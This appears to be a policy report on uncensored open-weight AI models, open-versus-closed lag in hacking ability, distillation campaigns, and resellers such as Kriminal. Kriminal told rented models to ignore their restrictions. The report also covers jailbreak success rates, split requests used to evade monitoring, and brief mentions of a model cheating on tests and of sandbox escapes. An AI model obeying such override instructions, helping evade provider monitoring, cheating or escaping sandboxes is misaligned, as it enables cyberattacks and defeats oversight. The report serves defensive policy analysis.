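Published totals differ because researchers counted different things. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives one of the most recent totals.

| Source | Data from | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that nobody had trained to refuse | 11,598 |
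| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories with labels that suggest weakened safeguards | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Altered models, compressed copies, merged models and harmful datasets | 12,360 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models altered by one common method | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models carrying any of three common labels | Over 6,500 |

Counts that use the same method over time show growth, though the totals cannot be read as a trend. Lin and colleagues found 42 new uncensored models on Hugging Face in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. NPR's figure of more than 6,000 is up from about 600 in 2024. Uncensored models remain a small part of Hugging Face, which had 3.27 million public repositories in November 2026, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

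Most of these counts rely on labels, which uploaders do not always use. Lin and colleagues tested keyword matching on models whose status they already knew, and it classified only 74 percent correctly. Their own method, which also considers what each model derives from, classified 99 percent correctly. Keyword matching can also include too many models. Sokhansanj's list included "roleplay", which may match models made for fiction whose developers never removed refusals.

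Repository counts overstate the number of distinct models because many repositories hold compressed versions of other models. Compressed versions made up about 75 percent of the models that Lin and colleagues counted and 66 percent of the repositories in the 10a Labs study. Ten compressed versions of one altered model give someone choosing a tool little more choice than a single version would.

Download counts are even harder to interpret. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, including those from bots and automated software tests. But a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers may add only one to the count. The public totals also contain duplicates, so *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal, deduplicated records. Neither the public totals nor the internal records include downloads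 from separate registries.

These download figures depend heavily on which models are counted. The average reported by Lin and colleagues implies about 179 million downloads, but ten models account for nearly half, and most of those are general-purpose models rather than uncensored derivatives. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads across all 8,608 repositories, not much more than the 38.4 million for one popular ordinary model.

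Sokhansanj also reports that compressed copies made up 47.5 percent of repositories but only 10.1 percent of downloads. The download figure seems to contradict 10a Labs, which treats compression as the step that makes a model usable, but the figure is probably too low. It implies about 4.3 million downloads for all compressed copies, while the account that 10a Labs identifies as the largest redistributor had 9.2 million in Sokhansanj's own data. Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and treated unlabelled files as uncompressed, which may explain the discrepancy.

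### Why copies survive removal

Compressed copies of an altered model stay on other people's pages after the model is deleted from its producer's page. If only a redistributor's copies are deleted, someone else can compress the model again. Even if Hugging Face deleted the model and every compressed copy, people would still have copies on private computers, and other sites might have them too. Lin and colleagues found 33 percent of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other platforms.

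Image models banned from one site have already reappeared on another. In May 2025, a site for sharing image models announced a ban on those that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Users organised an archive and uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The notice the site gave them probably helped. In November 2026, Hugging Face disabled five model files that contained hidden malware, but Faisal reports that a copy of one was still available from a separate registry. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told NPR that he was preparing in case platforms took altered models down.

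The second-largest redistributor in the 10a Labs study disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. They write that its 936 compressed models survive as copies elsewhere, but do not say how many they could still find. Hosting sites also remove models selectively. Stokel-Walker found that in October 2026 Hugging Face took down a model advertised for cyberattacks but left similar ones up.

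If developers mostly choose models that a registry makes easy to find and install, removing a model from that registry could reduce its use even though copies survive elsewhere. A determined criminal would look for another copy, but a casual misuser might not.

The concentration of redistribution matters for the same reason. The largest redistributor made 36 percent of the existing copies. If it stopped compressing new models, those copies would remain. More than a thousand other accounts could take over some of the work, and Hugging Face itself offers a compression service, but users might not trust these alternatives immediately. Twenty accounts received 85.8 percent of the downloads that Sokhansanj tracked, which suggests that people prefer suppliers they know. They have reason to, since at least two of the five files with hidden malware came from an account that advertised them as uncensored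 models.

Acting against redistributors would also affect lawful users, though how much depends on the redistributor. Uncensored models make up 80 percent of the largest redistributor's output. The third-largest has converted more than 26,000 models, but only 6 percent of them are uncensored, so closing its account would mostly remove ordinary models.

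## How far open-weight models lag and how defenders use the time

Defenders can prepare for a new AI ability during the months when only monitored closed models have it. This is the best argument that monitored services reduce the harm done with unmonitored models. It holds even if every misuser they block eventually switches to an open-weight model, as long as defenders finish preparing first.

### The adaptation buffer

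AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI out of malicious hands indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and strengthening safeguards. Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them and that society cannot yet reliably prevent them, but she thinks a permanent barrier would fail.

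Toner's reason is that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any fixed level of ability rapidly gets cheaper. A government can follow the most advanced models by watching a few very large computing centres, but to stop everyone from getting a model with a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it must watch more and more people. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to scrutinise anyone with a large enough plot of land.

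She would use the buffer to prepare operators of critical infrastructure, build defensive tools with the best models and plan for recovery from major attacks. To defend against biological weapons, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, preparing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these only as sketches because she is not an expert in either field.

In Toner's account, the buffer begins when people can clearly forecast an ability, which may be before any model has it. Suppose experts forecast an ability six months before a closed model reaches it, and an open-weight model matches the closed one five months later. Defenders then have 11 months instead of five. Better forecasts lengthen the buffer, and so do delays in releasing open equivalents. Toner favours both, so she is closer to her opponents than her title suggests. She supports keeping the newest models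 private for months or years, but not trying to contain their abilities permanently.

An article in Lawfare puts less value on delay, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and urging governments to concentrate on securing their own systems and private ones. Toner is not confident that preparation will be enough, because the buffer may be too short, the defences may be too hard to build, or a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

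### What AISI measured in July 2026

AISI estimates the lag by finding a closed model that performs about as well as an open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. Its July 2026 figure, based on two kinds of test, is four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

One is a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as website security, cryptography and working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years of it, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the closed models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five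 months before it.

The other test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, on which a model must carry out a 32-step attack without human help. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking, so V4-Pro lagged the best ones by more than seven months.

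The two ends of "four to seven months" are separate measurements, not a margin of error. GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on short tasks and by nearly seven on a sustained attack. AISI has more confidence in the short-task figure because it has many more short tasks than simulated networks. But an attacker who wants to leave the work to a model needs one that can sustain an attack, and the lag was longer for that ability.

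The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which would partly make up for its being a weaker model if its failures were due to chance. AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers, so its actual costs may have differed.

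The simulated network had no human defenders or security software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. However, AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

The estimate is also based on past results. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 matched closed models from the previous winter, but by then two newer closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had shown some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that its figure did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those gains.

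### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

For a few weeks, it looked as if open-weight models might take a long time to catch up. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in a part of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack, or exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 24 percent. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent.

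Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the full attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so these scores overstate what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

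Three weeks later, on August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent at finding known flaws, about the same as the 83.8 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. It was well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits, scoring 54.4 percent on ExploitBench against 78.0 percent, as KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports. Its ExploitBench score was still more than twice what AISI and CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

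In Anthropic's own tests, published in September, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. An open-weight model came close to matching it on this test in under five months. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

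Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. GLM-5.3 competes with its products, and evidence that a rival's open weights are dangerous supports rules that would mainly burden the rival. That interest does not easily explain the exploit count, because the count makes a competitor's model look nearly as good as one that Anthropic considered too risky for general release. The comparison of safeguards is more favorable to Anthropic, so it deserves more caution. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI, in a separate assessment of September 17, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. This supports its rank among open-weight models but not the finding that it nearly equals Mythos Preview.

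In October, the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the company's 13 simulated attacks and completed three of them at least once, the best result it had seen from an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular first saw similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. This suggests that open-weight models still lag further behind in sustained attacks than in single exploits.

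Irregular also planted flaws in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on its memory of the original code. Closed models do this too, so it is unclear how much memory distorts the measured lag. But scores on well-known software probably overstate how well any of these models would do on a company's private code.

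### What developers can do to the lag

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. It then published the weights under a permissive licence. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

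Two weeks adds little to a lag of almost five months. The extra time may have helped the partners, but if Anthropic's tests are right, it did not lead to safeguards that would slow an attacker much.

Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing hacking-related material from the training data while keeping general programming skills, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It announced the model on October 24 and promised the weights by November 4. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures before then.

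Users might also be able to train some of the missing ability back in. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share the same base model, and Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement to additional training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Few people have Z.ai's computing power and expertise, so Moonshot's omission could still keep the ability from most misusers, although they can download GLM-5.3 instead.

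Both cases show that the lag depends partly on what developers choose to teach their models. Distillation may also shorten the lag. Meanwhile, closed models keep improving. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 10 and described it as better at finding flaws. Defenders with access to it have a new head start, but only on tasks it can do that GLM-5.3 cannot.

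### Why there is no single lag

A model can be four months behind in one field and much further behind in another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking ability but closer to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability. The table shows how much the estimated lag depends on the test.

| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Comparable closed model | Lag |
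|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Browser exploits (Fasano and colleagues) | Mythos Preview | Almost 5 months |

It is also unusually easy to train a model to hack, because a program can check within seconds whether an attack on a test system worked. A developer can therefore train the model on huge numbers of attempts. In biology, a result may take weeks of laboratory work, so an open-weight model could catch up more slowly, though it could catch up faster if the relevant knowledge is already in published papers. The hacking figures do not show which will happen, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields.

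Even within hacking, the lag can almost vanish for some tasks. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the security company Aisle tested small, cheap open-weight models on the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, and the models reproduced much of the analysis. Fort concludes that the software and expertise built around a model matter more than the model itself. Aisle sells that software and expertise, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than discovering it in a large program, so the test does not show that the small models could replace Mythos Preview.

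Other evidence suggests that the surrounding software matters. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that the security researcher Niels Provos replicated some of Mythos Preview's findings with the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 by adding a program that organised their work. AISI had found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on short tasks, so a similar program might have made GLM-5.2 more dangerous too. Toner was worried about this kind of sudden improvement in a model already in circulation.

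### Whether defenders used the time

*Anthropic's Mythos reveals a growing security gap* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April to give defenders time to strengthen their systems. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could look for flaws in important software.

Fasano and colleagues put the total number of vulnerabilities found at more than 10,000. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation* mentions 271 in Firefox alone and thousands of severe ones across more than 1,000 open-source projects.

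Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. According to Aspen Digital, maintainers of the affected software had patched only 75 by May 22. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not design fixes fast enough.

Dividing the 75 patched flaws by the 10,000 found would be misleading, because the total may include flaws that nobody had yet reported to maintainers. The count also came only about six weeks after Anthropic announced the programme on April 7. At the same pace, maintainers would have patched about 240 flaws by late August, when GLM-5.3's weights became public. They may have worked faster after May and may have dealt with the most dangerous flaws first. But unless they sped up a great deal, many known flaws were probably still unpatched when attackers could first download a comparable model.

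Aspen Digital attributes the delay to the work that follows discovery, when someone must confirm that the flaw is real, design a fix and get it adopted. This is a fair defence of Anthropic, which cannot repair other people's software by itself. It also means finding more flaws would add little protection, whichever model finds them. According to eWeek, Z.ai says its GLM models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, and those also need fixing.

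The head start may have been worth less than its length suggests for another reason. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Glasswing's defenders mainly needed help finding flaws. A model that far ahead of trend at exploiting them should have kept its lead over open-weight models for longer than usual, yet GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview's exploit count in under five months.

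### Who can act within a few months

A fix protects only the people who install it. The *patch gap* is the time between a flaw's disclosure and the widespread installation of its fix. Attackers once needed weeks of expert work to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, but Mythos Preview could do it in hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

Installing fixes takes much longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* reports that even Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses takes seven days to get a fix to 90 percent of registered devices. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview completed all eight of its attacks before the first device would have updated automatically. With their filters switched off, publicly available Claude models could also build exploits, though less successfully.

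This creates a problem for Glasswing. Each published fix reveals a flaw to attackers, so clearing the backlog faster also gives them more flaws to exploit. Users who update promptly benefit, but a hospital that must test every update before installing it may be in more danger for a while, especially once attackers have an open-weight model that can exploit flaws quickly.

The time defenders have also depends on when they get access to the closed model. Suppose an open-weight model will match a closed one in five months, and an organisation needs four months to find its worst flaws, fix them and install the fixes. It will finish a month early if it gets the closed model on the first day, but a month late if it has to wait two months for access. Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview from the first day. Organisations outside the programme could benefit from the partners' repairs to shared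 software, but they could not use the model to check their own systems.

Some defences, such as developing a vaccine or replacing a power grid's control systems, usually take years, so a warning that comes only with the closed model would be too late. For these, the early forecast in Toner's argument matters more than the lag. She thought it was already clear when she wrote that AI would soon help novices create known pathogens, and that governments should start preparing at once, without waiting for an open-weight model to match a closed one.

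## How capability and access pass from the mainstream to the fringe

Removing a model's refusals is cheap, but training a capable model from scratch costs many millions. People on the fringe therefore depend on companies that can afford the training. Some of those companies publish their models for anyone to alter. Others keep their models closed, but rival developers copy some of their capabilities and resellers sell disguised access to them.

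### Open releases as raw material

When a company such as Alibaba or Z.ai publishes a model's weights, it passes on everything the model can do. Unless someone trains it further, an uncensored derivative is at best about as capable as the original. The evidence for this channel is stronger than for any other because researchers can often trace a derivative to its original model. 10a Labs did this and found that about half of recent uncensored uploads were derived from Chinese models.

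If one developer stopped publishing weights, people who remove refusals from open-weight models would still have new models to work on. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 each led a ranking of open-weight models before GLM-5.2 overtook them in June 2026. Three days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Alibaba introduced an early version of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters and promised to publish its weights too.

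A strong open-weight model can also replace things that criminals used to buy from one another. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon says attackers can download GLM-5.2 and build their own tools instead of paying for malicious models, jailbreaks or stolen access keys. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security has seen hackers on Russian-language forums discuss how easily they can jailbreak GLM-5.2, but he says much of the AI-generated malware in real attacks is not very good and most criminals still lack the skill to use AI on a large scale.

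The channel also depends on companies continuing to publish open-weight models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, has said openness is necessary "right now" for people to use the company's models. That reason is commercial and could change. Uren also mentions reports from July that the Chinese government was considering export controls on new open-weight models. Such controls would leave the fringe with fewer new models to build on.

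### What distillation copies

In distillation, a developer sends many tasks to a capable model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, to imitate its answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The teacher can also grade the student's answers or write new training tasks.

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, without access to the teacher's weights. Developers especially want the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, but Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training. Distillation therefore transfers less capability than an open release does, and that capability reaches uncensored derivatives only if the developer publishes the student's weights.

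Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a student model trained on its outputs. For the fringe, this matters less than the transfer of dangerous abilities, because people can remove an open-weight model's refusals anyway. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation from a leading model could help a student acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. It gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the effect.

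### The copying that Anthropic reports

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges: 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers.

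The September report describes further campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below assume that the counts for Alibaba and Moonshot cover all of May, June and July.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
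| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two developers were SenseTime, which bought records of Claude conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax. Anthropic believes that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect customers' exchanges with American models.

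The totals measure traffic, which is a poor guide to how much ability a student model gained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering and research into model design, which may also have improved its models but is not distillation.

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot inspect this evidence, but other American companies report similar copying, and the US government supports the accusation. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

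On September 8, three American security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) since 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how the companies develop models.

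### Whether distillation explains Kimi K3

The dispute over how much copying matters was most intense in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he did not think distillation could "explain away" K3's performance, Uren reports. AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, also thinks that people overstate the effect of distillation and that it is becoming less important as training methods change. Ball's doubt deserves some weight because it does not serve OpenAI, which competes with Moonshot. OpenAI later made its own accusation of wide-scale distillation against Moonshot, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*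 (Ruberry, 2026).

Lambert also objects to the phrase "distillation attacks". He thinks it confuses a standard training method with abuses such as jailbreaking and false identities, according to bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic* (2026), a summary of a post Lambert wrote in May. Anthropic does distinguish the two and objects only to covert copying without permission. But the phrase itself does not make that distinction, and Lambert thinks the confusion is influencing bills in Congress.

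K3's design provides some evidence for the doubters. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes unconventional techniques in the model, including a different way of keeping track of earlier text. A developer cannot copy a model's internal design by collecting its answers, and Claude's design is secret, so Moonshot did substantial engineering of its own. It could still have trained its new design on copied answers.

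Moonshot employee Randy Xia made a different argument in Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, responding to Kratsios' claim that K3 drew on Anthropic's Fable model. Xia pointed out that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that building a leading model in 15 days would be a world record. Fable had also been available for about three days in June before Anthropic's shutdown, but that adds little time. This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's outputs. It doesn't rule out copying from older Claude models, which Anthropic says Moonshot had been doing since at least February.

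When the dispute began, several researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the public evidence was thin, which was a reasonable criticism at the time. Anthropic's September report strengthened the case that Moonshot copied from Claude, but it includes no estimate of how much the copying contributed to K3's performance. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's outputs and compare the results. Anthropic could run a similar experiment on a smaller model and publish the scores.

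Anthropic also has reasons to emphasise distillation. The accused companies compete with it, and it supports restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. In its February account, it argues that Chinese progress does not show those restrictions have failed, because much of it depends on American models. These interests are a reason for more caution about its estimate of what the copying achieved, though they do not make its logs unreliable.

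The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked about a security company's suggestion that GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation. Xia was giving his own view, not a company statement. China's government has been more direct, insisting in July that the country's AI industry had advanced independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In September the Commerce Ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, as Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports.

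### How safeguards affect copying

Safeguards against misuse can also make a model harder to copy, though a developer may still be able to copy from a less protected one. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled so much of the material. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker.

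Zhipu's GLM-5.3 produced almost as many working browser exploits as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic says it has seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview. If Anthropic didn't miss any, Zhipu reached a similar level without distilling that model. The ability could have come from the other American model, from Zhipu's own training exercises or from both.

### Resold access and disguised services

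A reseller's customers use the closed model itself, on the developer's servers, and pay the reseller for each message or by the month. The reseller passes on neither weights nor training data. It may openly advertise Claude or ChatGPT at a discount, or it may present the service as an independent model with no restrictions.

Kriminal.ai did the latter. It advertised itself as an AI without filters and claimed on a cybercrime network that it was not a jailbreak of another company's model. ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, published its investigation of the site on August 19, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026).

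The code that Kriminal's website sent to visitors' browsers listed xAI's Grok as the main engine for all chats and OpenRouter as the route to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* also found Claude on the price list, although the code did not show how Kriminal obtained it. Kriminal had no model of its own. It added an instruction to each request telling the rented model to ignore its restrictions, and charged between $12.99 and $99 a month.

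The code is fairly strong evidence, because the operators had no obvious reason to invent a list that contradicted their advertising. When ThreatDown asked the service what it was, its reply named Grok 4, but the code named versions of Grok 3. Models are often wrong about their own identity, and ThreatDown rightly treats the reply as only suggestive. If the code was up to date, customers were mostly getting a model from early 2025, and ThreatDown's description of the service as "frontier AI" is too generous.

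Kriminal was probably small. Its operators claimed on its homepage to have more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, about eight per user, and because they were selling subscriptions, they had more reason to inflate these figures than to understate them. The investigation establishes how the service worked, but not whether anyone used it to commit a crime.

Every request Kriminal made to Grok went through xAI's servers, where xAI could refuse it, record it or close Kriminal's account. A count of "uncensored" services therefore overstates the size of the fringe if it includes sites like Kriminal, although a customer would have had good reason to think that Kriminal belonged there. Advertising may not distinguish these sites from fringe services. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found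 another subscription service, Luciferus, on a hacking forum, where the seller offered it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Kriminal's operators made much the same claim.

Cutting off such a service is harder in practice, because each supplier sees only part of it. A payment company, for example, sees a cryptocurrency transfer but not what the customer bought. The operators can also return under other names. In May 2026, Anthropic banned accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days and was soon using personal subscriptions under new identities. In another case, a single network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect.

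Resellers still have to buy or steal each new account, so repeated bans make their business less reliable. An altered model on a private machine doesn't need replacement accounts. Strict enforcement against resellers could therefore push some of their customers towards open-weight models. Bass expected GLM-5.2 to cause such a shift even without strict enforcement.

The scale of misuse through resold access is unclear. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has linked a rise in AI-assisted attacks to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets one program use another, in this case a model. The agency did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers. Only resold access would leave traces in the logs of a closed model's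 developer.

Some services mislead users in the opposite direction. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic believes one of these users was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. That user uploaded surveillance records of a targeted person, thinking they were dealing with a Chinese company, and the records reached an American one.

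### Using models together

People can use monitored and unmonitored models together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in 2024 that safeguarded and unsafeguarded models can be more harmful in combination than alone, and research in 2026 on training with safeguarded models' outputs supported this finding.

Anthropic's case reports show that people already divide work between models, though not necessarily across the two tiers. The developers of the covert research platform set it up so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to a more permissive model, and they kept using Claude for other work. Anthropic describes that model as a competitor's, so another company may also have been able to monitor those requests. A Chinese studio that ran deceptive dating apps used Claude for conversations and other providers' models for images and short replies.

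In such cases, each provider may see only requests that look harmless. The instructions for the dating apps looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed the deception. But a provider that monitors its service still has some evidence, which it can compare with what other providers have seen. Anthropic discovered both operations and shared its findings with other AI companies. If one of the models runs on a private machine, no provider can supply that part of the evidence.

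Banning someone from a monitored service such as Claude may reduce harm if they needed both that service and an uncensored model, because they lose part of their ability even though they keep the other model. Someone who used Claude as a substitute for the uncensored model can switch to it and carry on.

### What would stop if closed services closed

If every closed service shut down, resold access would end at once. Nobody could use a new closed model as a teacher or combine one with an uncensored derivative. But Chinese developers would keep the exchanges they had already collected and could continue training on them. A service like Kriminal could also switch to open-weight models such as the two it already rented.

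Open-weight models that people had already downloaded would still work, and developers could still distil from them. Since K3's weights are public, another company can distil from K3 without a fraudulent account. This would help weaker models catch up with K3, but developers would need other methods to surpass it.

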